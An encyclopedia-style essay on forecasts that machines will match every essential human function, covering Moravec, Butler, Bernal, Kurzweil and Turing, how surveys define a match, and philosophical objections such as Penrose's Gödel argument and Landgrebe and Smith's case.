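# Forecasts that machines will match every essential human function

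## The forecast and where it came from

In *Mind Children* (1988), a book about the future of robots, Hans Moravec wrote that people were "very near" the point at which "virtually no essential human function, physical or mental, will lack an artificial counterpart". Moravec ran the Mobile Robot Laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University. Scientists, engineers and novelists have held since the nineteenth century that machines will come to do everything human minds and bodies do, and his sentence is one of the plainest statements of that idea. Some versions cover only thought, while others include hands, eyes, hearts and lungs, and some give a date. Writers have drawn very different conclusions, ranging from longer lives for people who replace their failing parts to the end of human rule over the planet.

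Moravec expected machines to displace the human race. He argued that people pass on both their genes and a growing body of knowledge, which he called culture, that they keep in nervous systems, libraries and computers. Culture still depends on living people, but machines do more of the work of maintaining it every year. Once machines know enough to repair, reproduce and improve themselves without help, they can pass culture directly from one generation of machines to the next, and human DNA will no longer be needed.

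That conclusion explains why Moravec needed machines to match nearly every human function, since machines that could think brilliantly but could not mine ore or mend a motor would still need people. It also explains the role he gave the robot. Calculators, cameras and motorized arms each do something that people do, and a world could have a device for every human capacity without any single machine having more than a few. Moravec thought the separate inventions would be combined in the intelligent robot, a machine able to think and act as a human does, "however inhuman it may be in physical or mental detail". He was therefore making two separate claims, that every human function will have a counterpart in some machine and that one kind of machine will have them all.

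### Coverage, quality and time

The forecast predicts how much of human ability machines will cover, how good the machine counterparts will be, and how soon they will arrive. Each prediction could be wrong independently of the others.

The word "virtually" leaves room for a few exceptions, but the forecast's scope depends largely on what "essential" means. Moravec's own restatement three years later is the best guide to what he meant. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) wrote that advanced robots "could replace human beings in every essential task", with machines running the companies and doing the research as well as the productive work. "Essential" therefore seems to mean whatever a society needs done to keep going, which wouldn't require a machine that digests food. But "human function, physical or mental" also naturally describes what a kidney or an eye does, and other writers have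 meant that. The two readings call for different evidence, since machines might do all the jobs before anyone has built a good artificial liver.

Machines can match human functions to different degrees. Moravec expected robots to match humans in perception and movement and surpass them in reasoning. He reported that in 1991 two desk-sized computers could play chess at grandmaster level, while robotics could produce only a complex and unreliable machine for finding and moving the pieces. By a much weaker standard than his, that machine would count as a counterpart of the human hand, but the forecast would then be easy to satisfy and not very interesting.

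"Very near" is the hardest part to pin down. Kirkus Reviews (1988) quoted the book's opening, in which Moravec said he believed that "robots with human intelligence will be common within fifty years", or by 2038. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, recalled that *Mind Children* had put humanlike performance in ten-thousand-dollar personal computers forty years off, in 2028. In the 1991 essay he placed the robots that could take over every essential task under the heading "2050+". These dates need not conflict, because the first is for robots becoming common, the second is for computers at a certain price, and the third is for a whole economy. But the broadest claim has the latest date, some sixty years after the book, which is near only on the evolutionary timescale Moravec had in mind.

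### Butler's successors and Bernal's cylinder

The English writer Samuel Butler outlined this argument 125 years earlier. In *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863), a letter to The Press of Christchurch, New Zealand, he argued that machines were progressing far faster than animals and plants had. He wrote that we were "creating our own successors" by giving machines more power every day and more ability to regulate themselves, which would serve them as intellect had served humanity. He predicted that people would eventually be to machines what dogs and horses are to people.

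Butler saw a gap in his own case, which was that machines needed people to feed them, repair them and above all make more of them. He granted that machines were already helping to build machines, but thought anything like true mechanical reproduction was so far off that he could hardly picture it. Moravec later filled this gap by predicting robots that could reproduce and improve themselves. It is hard to judge how seriously Butler meant the letter, since it ends by proposing the immediate destruction of every machine on earth. But its argument is serious enough. Butler argued from a trend and did not try to list what people can do and check the machines against the list.

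The physicist J. D. Bernal, in *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), began instead with the body. He argued that people had been adding to themselves ever since an ape-like ancestor picked up a stone, later with clothes and spectacles, but that nearly all these additions stayed outside the living tissue. He thought the decisive step would be to put them inside. In his view, the ordinary body served a thinking person poorly. He estimated that a civilized worker's limbs used nine-tenths of the energy in the food and were of little use in return.

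Bernal then described the replacement part by part. The brain would sit in a short rigid cylinder, in circulating fluid at a steady temperature, and an artificial heart, lungs and digestive system would supply it with blood. The eyes would look into an optical box that could switch between periscopes, telescopes and microscopes. Crustacean-like limbs would range from fine manipulators to heavy levers, and the owner would attach different apparatus for walking, fast travel and flight. Because nerve impulses are electrical, surgeons could connect nerves to machinery so that signals passed both ways, and could add senses that nobody has, such as one for radio waves. Last, and much later, he supposed, synthetic devices might replace individual brain cells without breaking the continuity of consciousness.

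Bernal's forecast differs from those of Butler and Moravec in two ways. In his scheme no rival replaces anyone, because the same person goes on living with different parts. Those parts also need not be metal or plastic. He allowed that the system supplying the blood might consist largely of living organs, since by "artificial" he meant designed and assembled by people.

### Kurzweil's quarter of a century

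The American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had led the teams behind an early reading machine for print and an early large-vocabulary speech recognizer, gave the forecast a deadline. In *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), an article for Scientific American, he wrote that "within a quarter of a century" machines would exhibit "the full range of human intellect, emotions and skills", from music to physical movement. His forecast is narrower than Bernal's because it leaves out bodily organs such as the heart and liver, but wider than Moravec's list of essential tasks in that it includes emotions. Kurzweil predicted that machines would exhibit emotions and be very convincing when they claimed to have them, but he conceded later in the article that no objective test can settle whether anything is conscious.

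The start of the quarter of a century is uncertain because the magazine reused older material on robots. Moravec's *Rise of the Robots* first appeared in 1999, and Scientific American's later version includes driverless-car contests from 2005 and 2007. Kurzweil was also making similar claims in 1999. If his sentence dated from that year, the deadline would have passed in 2024.

The evidence favors 2008 as the year Kurzweil was counting from, which puts the deadline at about 2033. The Scientific American editors' note gives 2008 as the year of the original printing. In the article, Kurzweil refers to *The Singularity Is Near*, published in 2005, as his recent book and reports that the Human Genome Project finished in 2003. He also expects machines to overtake people early in "this century", whereas in *The Web Within Us* (Kurzweil, 1999) he wrote about "the next century". An editor could in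 principle have updated these details and left an older interval unchanged, but that is a less natural reading.

### Function, counterpart and extrapolation

In the sense these forecasts require, a function is what a capacity does, described by its inputs, outputs and effects, not its material. The heart's function is to keep blood moving at sufficient pressure. Muscle does this in people, but a pump could do it too. An artificial counterpart is a machine or device that does what a human capacity does, whether or not it works the same way.

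Hardly anyone objects to this way of talking about pumping blood or adding numbers, but feelings are more contentious. The novelist and poet Brad Leithauser raised the problem in *No Loyalty to DNA* (1989), his review of *Mind Children* for The New Yorker. He picked out a passage in which Moravec designs the software for a robot that learns. Moravec gives the name "pain" to messages that interrupt whatever the robot is doing, and "pleasure" to messages that make it more likely to continue. A few lines later, he drops the quotation marks and treats the words as though they meant the same for robots as for people. He was entitled to do this if pain is nothing more than its function, but otherwise he had only designed a warning signal and called it pain. Leithauser thought Moravec might well be right that the mind is a kind of machine, and supposed that most experts would agree. But he objected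 that Moravec took this for granted when nearly everything else in the book depended on it.

Extrapolation means extending a measured trend past the last measurement. *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (Moravec, 1978) extrapolates from the cost of computing, which had fallen by a factor of ten every five years since the 1950s. Twenty years contain four such periods, so the cost would fall by a factor of ten thousand (10 × 10 × 10 × 10) by the end of the century, but only if the trend held.

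The same essay contains a much shakier extrapolation. Evolution, Moravec wrote, took about 300 million years to get from the first neuron to the worm, about as long again to reach simple vertebrates, and another 300 million to reach human beings. Engineers had electronic switches by 1920, computers by 1950 and "semi-intelligent machines" by 1980. Equating thirty years of engineering with 300 million of evolution, Moravec forecast truly smart machines by 2010. This extrapolation uses no measured quantity. Moravec had to choose which invention corresponds to the worm, and a different choice would have moved the date.

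Kurzweil answered the common criticism that forecasters extrapolate without asking what might change the trend. He argued that technology is an evolutionary process, which speeds up because it builds on its own earlier results, including better means of making further progress. He identified the resources it draws on as its own growing order and the chaos of its surroundings, and called them "essentially without limit". This is a reason to expect the trend to continue, but a very general one that doesn't identify which hardware will keep computing on schedule. John McCarthy, the computer scientist who had founded the Stanford laboratory where Moravec did his doctoral work, raised this kind of objection to the manuscript of *Mind Children*. In his *Review of Moravec's Mind Children*, he told Moravec that many of the book's ideas for building nanocomputers involved "wishful thinking", and that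 Moravec had not sufficiently admitted it. Even if the trend continues, it may measure the wrong thing. Kurzweil himself called processing power necessary but not sufficient for human-level intelligence, and thought the software mattered more.

### Possible, likely, and by a given date

An artificial counterpart is possible if nothing in logic or physics rules it out, but calling it likely is a claim about the probability that it will ever arrive. A dated forecast gives the probability that it will arrive before a certain year, which can't be higher than the probability that it will ever arrive. For example, someone might reasonably give a 95 percent chance that an artificial hand as good as a human one will arrive at some point, and a 20 percent chance that it will arrive by 2033.

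Writers on this subject easily slip from calling something possible to calling it inevitable. Leithauser, impressed by the size of Moravec's numbers, asked whether duplicating the mind, if possible, was not also inevitable. It is not, because many possible things are never built, either because they cost too much or because people stop wanting them. Butler was certain of the outcome but named no year, so the passage of time could not prove him wrong. Bernal was more careful than either. He asked readers to take his account of the mechanical body as "a fable", since surgery and biochemistry were too young to show how the change would come about, and he gave his scheme as a whole, or something like it, "about an even chance" of happening. He set no date, whereas Kurzweil set one but gave no probability. Bernal also began his book with a warning that applies to all these writers, himself included,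 that human reason has never learned to distinguish the future people desire from the future that will happen.

A full defense of the forecast, including a date and Moravec's conclusion, depends on several steps, listed below, and doubt accumulates with each one. If each of five steps has an 80 percent chance of holding, assuming the earlier ones hold, the whole argument has only about a 33 percent chance (0.8⁵).

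1. Say what would count as a match, for feeling and understanding as well as for lifting and adding, and say it before the machines arrive.
2. Show that a machine can reproduce the whole person if machines can reproduce the parts, as Alan Turing argued in 1948.
3. Estimate how much computing the brain does, and extrapolate the cost of computing to the year when a machine can do as much.
4. Show that actual machines are closing the gap, which cheap computing does not guarantee. The evidence differs for thought, for movement and manual skill, and for organs and senses, and so does the rate of progress.
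5. Show that machines able to match people will go on to replace them. Moravec's reason was competition: societies that automate will outgrow those that don't.

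## What would count as a match

Whether Moravec's sentence is true depends on what its words cover. If the only essential human functions were adding numbers and lifting heavy loads, the sentence was already true when he wrote it, because calculators and forklifts could do both. It is an extremely bold forecast if the essential functions include everything the most gifted people can do and a single machine has to do all of it for less than a person's wage. Before comparing the sentence with any machine, a reader has to settle six questions: which functions are essential, how good a person the machine has to equal, whether one machine must do everything, whether it has to work inside a human body, what it may cost, and whether it must resemble people in its inner workings as well as its behavior.

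### Which functions, and how well

Survey researchers have mostly chosen paid work, which is convenient because jobs have names and lists of tasks. That choice leaves out what people do without pay or without trying, such as keeping a friend company or fighting off an infection. Even within paid work, a match is hard to define. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked experts when a machine would exist that could do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They later thought they should perhaps have explained whether "most" meant most of the professions that exist or the professions that most working people do. A machine that could drive, clean, cook and serve in shops might replace many workers and still fail at most professions, because so many professions are done by few people.

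One expert wrote back that they could not say what a "typical human" was. The complaint is fair, because a typical human can't remove an appendix. Müller and Bostrom presumably meant that a machine should operate as well as a typical surgeon. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a survey from 2019, avoids the problem by comparing machines with the median person paid to do each task. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) requires the machine to beat a professional at the 90th percentile, but only in occupations that are mainly non-physical. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the research organization RAND, lists an even stricter definition, under which machines must equal or exceed the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive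 tasks.

### One machine or many, in the body or outside it, and at what price

Engineers would find it much easier to build a separate device for each human function than one robot that has them all. The forecasting site Metaculus has a question about the first general AI, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, that requires "a single unified software system". That system must get through two hours of questioning by judges trying to identify it as a machine and also, with suitable robot hardware, assemble a detailed model car from instructions. The 2019 survey was instead about what machines could do collectively. With a collection of devices, though, someone still has to do the work of choosing among them and carrying information from one to the next.

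Whether the counterpart sits inside a body depends on whom it is meant to serve. A microphone and a speech-recognition program can replace a human ear for a company that wants its phone calls transcribed, but they cannot restore a deaf woman's hearing unless something connects them to her nerves. Moravec's robots had to work in mines and factories, so they could be separate from human bodies, whereas Bernal's limbs and lungs had to keep a particular person alive.

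Price matters less to the claim that a counterpart exists, since one working prototype would prove it at any cost. It matters a lot to Moravec's conclusion that machines will displace people, because an employer has little reason to buy a robot that costs more than the worker. The Forecasting Research Institute allows running costs of up to five times those of equivalent human labor. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, from when people widely use it and when it measurably changes the economy. They point out that a researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

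### Harnad's hierarchy of Turing tests

The remaining choice is between matching what people do and matching how they do it. In 1950, Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine. If the judge cannot tell them apart, Turing argued, the judge has no grounds for saying that only one of them thinks. In *Minds, Machines and Turing* (2000), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad extended this into a hierarchy of tests, each requiring the machine to match people in more respects than the one before.

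| Level | What the machine has to match | Reading of the forecast that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| t1 | A fragment of human ability, such as playing chess | Every function has a counterpart in some device |
| T2 | Everything a person can do by exchanging written messages | Machines match human thought, so far as people can express it in words |
| T3 | Everything a person can do in the world, including seeing, moving and handling objects | One robot thinks and acts as a human does |
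| T4 | The internal workings as well, so that surgeons could swap parts between machine and person | Artificial parts take over from living ones inside the body |
| T5 | The physical makeup, down to the molecules | None of the forecasts requires this |

The small "t" stands for "toy". Harnad reasoned that there are always more ways to produce a fragment of a system's abilities than to produce all of them, so a machine that produces only a fragment may work in a way that would never extend to the rest. A large enough collection of toys could still satisfy the claim that every human function has a match in some machine.

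To pass T2, Harnad requires a machine to keep up a correspondence with many people, for a lifetime if need be, because fooling some judges for an evening proves very little. This makes T2 harder than the party game people usually picture. He still considers writing too narrow a test. If a pen pal enclosed a blue object with a letter and asked for comments on it, a computer without senses could not perceive the object. The Metaculus judges may send images and audio, so their conversation test goes somewhat beyond T2. Harnad also accepts the philosopher John Searle's argument that someone could follow a program's rules for answering letters in Chinese without understanding any Chinese.

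Harnad thinks T3 is decisive, and he defends this with a thought experiment. Suppose you learn today that nine close friends you have had for forty years are all man-made. Three have insides quite unlike a human's and do not bleed. Three have internal workings that match yours but are made of synthetic materials, and three are made of the same biological molecules as you. Harnad asks which of them you could safely deprive of civil rights. He answers that you could deprive none of them, because the differences under the skin give you no good reason to doubt that any of them has a mind. This is persuasive about how we ought to treat them, but it doesn't establish that they have minds, and Harnad himself holds that no test could. He also allows that the inner workings may matter indirectly, if it turns out that only machines built in certain ways can pass T3.

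T3 is the natural standard for a forecast about thinking and acting. Moravec asked only for T3, since he let builders make the details of his robot as inhuman as they liked. T3 is the wrong standard for organs, because a robot with no blood could pass it without having anything that functions as a kidney. Bernal's replacement parts need something closer to T4, though perhaps only where they join the body. An artificial heart has to connect to the same blood vessels as a living one, but full T4 requires parts to be interchangeable at every scale.

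### The definitions in the surveys of AI researchers

Harnad's tests do not require a machine to be better or cheaper than people, but the best-known surveys require both. For the surveys' purposes, it does not matter whether anyone can tell the machine from a person. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) asked about two milestones. One was high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the first survey in the series, defines HLMI in the same words.

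The other milestone is full automation of labor. Grace and colleagues counted an occupation as fully automatable once "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers", and full automation of labor arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable". This definition and the one for HLMI both end with "Think feasibility, not adoption", so it is enough that such machines could be built. For HLMI, they told respondents to "ignore aspects of tasks for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous", such as "being accepted as a jury member", and they gave the same instruction about occupations.

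These definitions settle most of the six choices. They cover the work that human workers do, allow any number of machines, require the machines to cost less than a person, and apply regardless of how the machines work internally. But "better than human workers" could mean better than the average worker or better than the best.

Respondents placed the two milestones about seventy years apart, although they look like nearly the same event because occupations consist largely of tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know why. They suggest that some people may have thought of physical work only when the question mentioned occupations, or may have taken full automation to mean that employers had actually adopted the machines. Sarma and colleagues made the second mistake when they wrote that full automation of labor requires economic deployment as well as capability, which the instruction about feasibility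 rules out. They also attributed to the survey by Grace and colleagues the much weaker wording used by Müller and Bostrom, which refers to most professions and a typical human.

The abbreviation HLMI is easy to misread because sources define it differently. In the AI Futures Project's survey *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, it stands for "human-level machine intelligence" and covers only cognitive tasks. Machines that could not make a bed might meet that definition but would not meet the one Grace and colleagues used.

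### Jurors, parents and friends

The instruction about juries excludes some roles from the forecast, which is reasonable only if those roles are not functions. A machine could in principle listen to evidence, weigh it and vote, as a juror does. But part of the point of a jury is that members of the community judge the accused, and better reasoning would not make a machine a member of the community. Being a juror is in this sense a status that people confer, rather than a function like weighing evidence. Similarly, a forged banknote may be physically identical to a real one, but it is not money because the central bank did not issue it.

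People can also change the rules by which they confer a status. A legislature could vote to admit machines as jurors, so "intrinsically advantageous" seems the wrong description of a human juror's position. Respondents to the 2019 survey in *Forecasting AI Progress* were told to ignore tasks "legally or culturally restricted to humans", which describes jury service better.

A similar distinction applies to parenthood. Feeding a child, teaching her to read and keeping her away from the stove are functions that a machine might come to perform well, but being her parent is a relationship with its own history and duties. A human nanny who did all this work better than the parents would not become the child's mother, so the obstacle applies to humans as well as machines.

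Friendship is harder to classify. No law reserves it for humans, and Harnad assumes in his thought experiment that man-made beings could be close friends for forty years. Friendship is a function if a friend only has to give good company and sound advice. If a friend also has to care about you, it depends on whether caring is a function, and the same question is open for consciousness.

It seems best to count the work these roles involve but not the status of being human, provided the forecaster names the excluded roles beforehand. Otherwise a defender could excuse any failure by deciding afterwards that the task had required a human. The exclusion also weakens what the forecast can support, because if people insist on human jurors and parents, machines could match every function without making people dispensable.

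### Caring for a frail person at home

Suppose a woman of 88 lives alone and has a sore hip. A carer comes every morning to lift her out of bed, notice whether she is in distress, judge whether the hip needs a doctor, and talk with her over breakfast. The carer also has to answer to the family and an employer if something goes wrong.

Suppose engineers have built three machines. A hoist lifts the woman as safely as a typical carer would. A camera system notices distress as often as a typical carer, but less often than an excellent nurse who has known her for years. A program judges her symptoms as well as a good doctor and is pleasant to talk to. Together they cost twice as much as the carer. Have machines matched the carer?

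On the most generous reading, machines have matched human carers, since there is a machine that does each of the four tasks (lifting, noticing, judgment and conversation) at least as well as a typical carer. They have not if the standard is the best human carer, because the camera system falls short of it.

Whether machines can match human accountability depends on which functions count. The supplier could explain the program's decisions and pay compensation for its mistakes, which may be all the family wants. But if the family wants the decision to have been made by a particular person who can be ashamed of it or lose a license over it, the machines don't provide that. A forecaster could count this as a function the machines lack or treat it as a human status, like a juror's, and the survey instruction does not make clear which.

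The result changes again if one machine must do everything. The woman tells the program that her hip hurts more than usual, but the hoist isn't connected to the program and lifts her as it always does. A human carer would have changed her grip. Linking the devices might solve that problem, but a single machine in the T3 sense would also have to make the bed, help her wash and do whatever else she needed that morning.

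An artificial body part could make some of this work unnecessary. If a good artificial hip let the woman get up by herself, it would replace a function she had lost, and nobody would need to lift her. It would not help her neighbor, who has a weak heart, and someone else would still have to provide the conversation and the judgment.

The machines cost too much to count as a match under the definitions used by Grace and colleagues, which require them to be cheaper than human workers. They would qualify under a ceiling of five times the human cost, like the Forecasting Research Institute's. The hoist needs only to lift safely, so its inner workings don't matter. Conversation is different if the woman is comforted by believing that someone feels sorry for her. Even if the program found the right words every morning, her family might still disagree about whether it had matched the carer.

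## From replacing parts to replacing the whole

Alan Turing argued that machines could think in *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. His main positive reason was that engineers could already imitate any small part of a man. Microphones imitated the ear, television cameras imitated the eye, and self-correcting motors could keep a remote-controlled robot balanced. He thought electrical circuits had the essential properties of nerves, because they could store information and carry it from place to place. He therefore suggested that one way to build a thinking machine would be to replace every part of a man with machinery, using cameras, microphones, loudspeakers, wheels and an "electronic brain".

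Turing thought this was probably the "sure" way to build a thinking machine, but rejected it as too slow and impracticable. With the techniques of 1948, the machine would be immense, even if the brain stayed in one place and controlled the body from a distance. It would have to roam the countryside to find things out for itself, which would put the public in danger. It would still have no contact with food, sex, sport or much else that interests people. He proposed instead building a brain with almost no body and testing it on games, languages, translation, codes and mathematics. He suspected that learning a language depended too much on senses and movement to be feasible, though language models have since learned to write fluently mostly from text.

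### The gap in the argument

Turing did not set out his reasoning in numbered steps, but it needs something like these:

1. Machinery can imitate each small part of a person.
2. A person consists entirely of such parts, connected in certain ways.
3. So machinery can imitate all the parts together, connected in the same ways.
4. A machine made of those imitations would do whatever the person does, including think.

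The third statement doesn't follow from the first two, just as the passengers on a bus can't all take the last seat even though any one of them can. An artificial heart keeps a patient alive partly because living kidneys still clean the blood and living marrow still renews it. Replacing those as well would remove the support that the artificial heart relied on. Parts also do more than people usually realize. The inner ear senses balance as well as sound, so someone whose inner ears were replaced with microphones might hear perfectly well but keep losing their balance.

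The argument works if each replacement must meet a much higher standard, reproducing every electrical, chemical and mechanical effect that the original had on its neighbors. The first swap then makes no difference to the rest of the body, so the engineer can approach the second part as if she had never touched the first, and continue until nothing original is left. But microphones and cameras are then no longer evidence for the first premise, because neither comes close to that standard.

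Functionalism is the view that what makes a mental state the state it is is its causal role, meaning its causes and effects. On this view, pain is whatever state usually results from bodily damage and leads to wincing, worry and a wish for it to stop. Nerve cells fill that role in people, and if circuits filled it in a robot, the robot would be in pain. An engineer could therefore make replacement parts from any material, and ignore their other effects, as long as they preserved these roles. If functionalism is false, a machine might do everything a person does and still have no mind because it is made of the wrong material.

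The view has several versions. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) describe computational functionalism, which holds that a system's computational organization determines whether it is conscious. They point out that someone can believe this and still deny that digital computers could be conscious, for instance if they think the right computation has to be analog, using continuously varying quantities instead of zeros and ones. They also distinguish which outputs a system gives for which inputs from how it produces them. For example, two programs can sort the same list into the same order by different methods.

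The difference in method limits what Turing's argument can support. A chatbot might match a person's conversation without containing anything that corresponds to the person's parts. If so, an argument about replacing those parts gives no reason to think the chatbot has a mind.

### A brain replaced layer by layer

Moravec's *After Life* (1989), an essay adapted from *Mind Children*, started from the body, as Turing had. Artificial organs were already keeping many people alive, and Moravec expected them to become better than the originals. He argued that putting a human brain into a robot body would still leave people with their biggest handicap, the brain's limited and fixed intelligence, so he imagined replacing the brain too.

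The patient lies awake in an operating room, her skull numbed, beside a computer that has no program. A robot surgeon places a hand fitted with microscopic instruments on the surface of her brain. The instruments map the chemistry of the top few millimeters and record the pulses between neurons. The surgeon uses these measurements to write a program that models the layer. The program gets the same inputs as the living tissue, and the surgeon adjusts it until its outputs match almost perfectly.

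While the patient holds down a button, electrodes override the living layer and send the program's outputs to the rest of her brain. If she notices no difference, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the tissue and repeats the process on the layer beneath. When the skull is empty, the surgeon lifts the hand away. The old body dies, and the patient opens her eyes in a new one.

In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, Moravec has the surgeon replace clumps of about 100 neurons instead. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, so this would take about 860 million replacements, or about 27 years at one per second. He considered the procedure a real possibility for the foreseeable future, but said it would support his argument equally well as a thought experiment.

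The story is persuasive because each step is so small. Nobody would expect replacing a hundred of her neurons to destroy her mind, and it is hard to name the step that would. But removing sand from a heap one grain at a time eventually destroys the heap, even though no single grain makes the difference between a heap and no heap.

The patient also learns less from the button than she seems to. Her speech and finger movements are outputs of her brain, so if the program reproduces every output, she will report no difference even if she has stopped experiencing anything. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), John Searle imagined a patient who goes blind during such an operation while her voice, out of her control, keeps describing what is in front of her. The philosopher David Chalmers replied that a patient whose brain was still organized the same way would presumably believe what she said.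 She would then be perfectly rational but wrong about nearly all of her own experience. Chalmers thought it much more plausible that her experience would stay the same. His argument makes it seem unlikely that her experience would fade, but doesn't rule it out.

Even if the machine that replaced a person were conscious, it might be somebody else. Moravec held that a person is the pattern and process going on in a body, not the body itself, and that "the rest is mere jelly". He accepted that two fresh copies would be one person until their experiences diverged. Whether he was right matters to someone who hopes to live longer by replacing her parts, as in Bernal's scheme, but not to a factory owner looking for a robot welder.

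### Von Neumann's challenge

John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped design some of the first electronic computers, gave a talk on computers at Princeton in 1948. Jaynes (2003), a physicist who was there, recalled in *Probability Theory* that someone in the audience objected that a mere machine can't really think. Von Neumann answered that if the questioner would say "precisely what it is that a machine cannot do", he could always make a machine that would do just that. Jaynes concluded that the only things machines can't do in principle are those that people can't describe in detail and those that would take infinitely many steps.

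Taken literally, von Neumann's boast is false. Turing had proved in 1936 that no machine can determine correctly, for every program, whether it will ever stop, and that task is easy to describe precisely. This does little to support the doubters, because as far as anyone knows people can't do it either. A more practical problem is that a precise description of a result, such as a pill that cures every cancer, may not include any way to achieve it.

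Jaynes's exception for things people can't describe in detail has also proved wrong, but this time because machines can do more than it allowed. Nobody can write down how to recognize a friend's face, yet programs trained on examples can now recognize faces. Their builders had to tell right answers from wrong ones, which is much easier than describing how to reach a right answer.

The challenge is most useful as a demand that critics be specific. Some critics can name a task they expect machines to fail at, so they deny that machines can match human performance. Others accept that a machine might succeed at every task but say it could still feel and understand nothing, so they deny that performance brings experience with it. A working machine can refute the first objection but not the second.

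### Objections to matching performance

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early researcher on machine translation, did name a task. *A Demonstration of the Non-Feasibility of Fully-Automatic High-Quality Machine Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1959) used the sentence "The box was in the pen", from a little story about a boy looking for his toy box. Readers know that the pen is a playpen because a toy box won't fit inside a writing pen. A translating machine would need to know such facts too, and there are infinitely many. As Macklovitch (1995) quotes him, someone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer these facts when they need them instead of storing them all, and Macklovitch took this ability to be the core of the difficulty.

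Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and prominent early critic of AI, credited Bar-Hillel with identifying the "first-step fallacy", the mistake of treating early success as evidence that the whole project will succeed. Dreyfus remarked that climbing a hill gives no assurance of reaching the sky by continuing. Turing's list of parts makes this mistake easy, because once the ear, the eye and the limbs are done, the brain looks like one remaining item, though it may be nearly all of the work.

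This is a good objection to measuring progress by counting parts, but it doesn't show that the last step is impossible or even far away. Dreyfus went further than the objection allows when he suggested in 1965 that digital computers might be near the limit of what they could do. *AI prediction case study 2*, an assessment of his 1965 paper, credits him with seeing how much trouble ambiguity and context would give computers, but faults him for not foreseeing that researchers would find ways around it. Dreyfus also argued that a computer-controlled arm could not reasonably be expected to move fast enough for ping-pong. Papert (1968) mocked this argument in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, and robots have since played the game against people.

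Current language models can also explain which kind of pen holds a toy box. Bar-Hillel chose that example to show what machines would never manage, so the models' success is better evidence than success at a task their builders picked. It still doesn't show how much remains for machines to match.

#### Penrose and Gödel's theorem

The physicist Roger Penrose argued that no computer could do what mathematicians do. He relied on a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 about systems of formal rules for proving statements of arithmetic. Gödel showed how to construct, for any such system that is consistent and strong enough, a sentence equivalent to the claim that the system can't prove that sentence. If the system proved it, the system would contradict itself. Since the system is consistent, it can't prove the sentence, so the sentence is true.

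The philosopher J. R. Lucas used Gödel's theorem in 1961 to argue that no machine can match the human mind, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* recounts. He reasoned that a theorem-proving computer follows formal rules, so there is a true sentence that it can't prove but a person can see is true. Adding that sentence to the computer's axioms doesn't help, because the enlarged system has another true sentence that it can't prove.

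Penrose's version, which *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* quotes from the same encyclopedia, is about the mathematician's knowledge of herself:

1. Suppose that some formal system, F, captures all my powers of reasoning.
2. I know that my reasoning is sound, so F is sound. So is F′, which is F plus the assumption that I am F.
3. I therefore know that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ can't prove that sentence, although it should contain everything I can work out on the assumption that I am F. So I am not F.

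Penrose inferred that mathematical understanding isn't computation, and he looked for its source in quantum processes that present-day physics does not fully explain.

The second step is the weak one, because people don't know that their reasoning is sound. Another of Gödel's theorems is that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, and the same applies to people if they are such systems. Lucas answered that human inconsistencies are mistakes, which people drop when they notice them. That is probably true of most people, but Penrose's argument requires certainty. Paul Benacerraf, a philosopher of mathematics, added that the rules of a human mind might be too complicated for anyone to construct a Gödel sentence for them.

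C. H. Whiteley replied to Lucas with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Everyone except Lucas can consistently assert it, but nobody would conclude that Lucas has a lesser kind of mind. *Provability of Consistency* (2026) disputes the supposed blind spot itself. It concedes that a machine can't prove the usual formal statement of its own consistency, but argues that this statement is stronger than consistency requires. It also argues that the standard axioms of arithmetic can be used to verify in another way that derivations from them contain no contradiction.

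Even if Penrose were right, a machine's inability to prove certain specially constructed sentences wouldn't stop it from doing ordinary work, or most mathematics. In 1939 Turing divided mathematical reasoning into ingenuity and intuition. *On AI and Progress in Mathematics* (2026) argues that programs that learn to prove theorems show that part of the intuition can be learned as well, and leaves open whether all of it can. Penrose's conclusion also applies only to computers. If brains use some undiscovered physics, engineers might one day build a device that uses it too.

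#### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith gave a different reason in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). They argued that human intelligence belongs to a complex system, the brain and body together. The elements of such a system keep changing how they interact, its behavior depends on its surroundings, and it never settles into a fixed range of states that a researcher could sample. In their view, mathematics can't model such a system accurately enough to reproduce its behavior. Landgrebe and Smith concluded that no computer will match human intelligence, since computers can run only mathematical models.

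But matching a capacity doesn't require an accurate model of the system that has it. Meteorologists can't say whether it will rain in Pittsburgh on a particular day next spring, yet their models can generate realistic spring weather. Similarly, a machine that replaces a carer has to respond sensibly to the woman with the sore hip, but it doesn't have to say what that carer would have said. In an earlier paper (2019), Landgrebe and Smith argued that, for mathematical reasons, no machine could master human dialogue. Language models now converse fluently on almost any subject, so the argument has failed on the example they chose.

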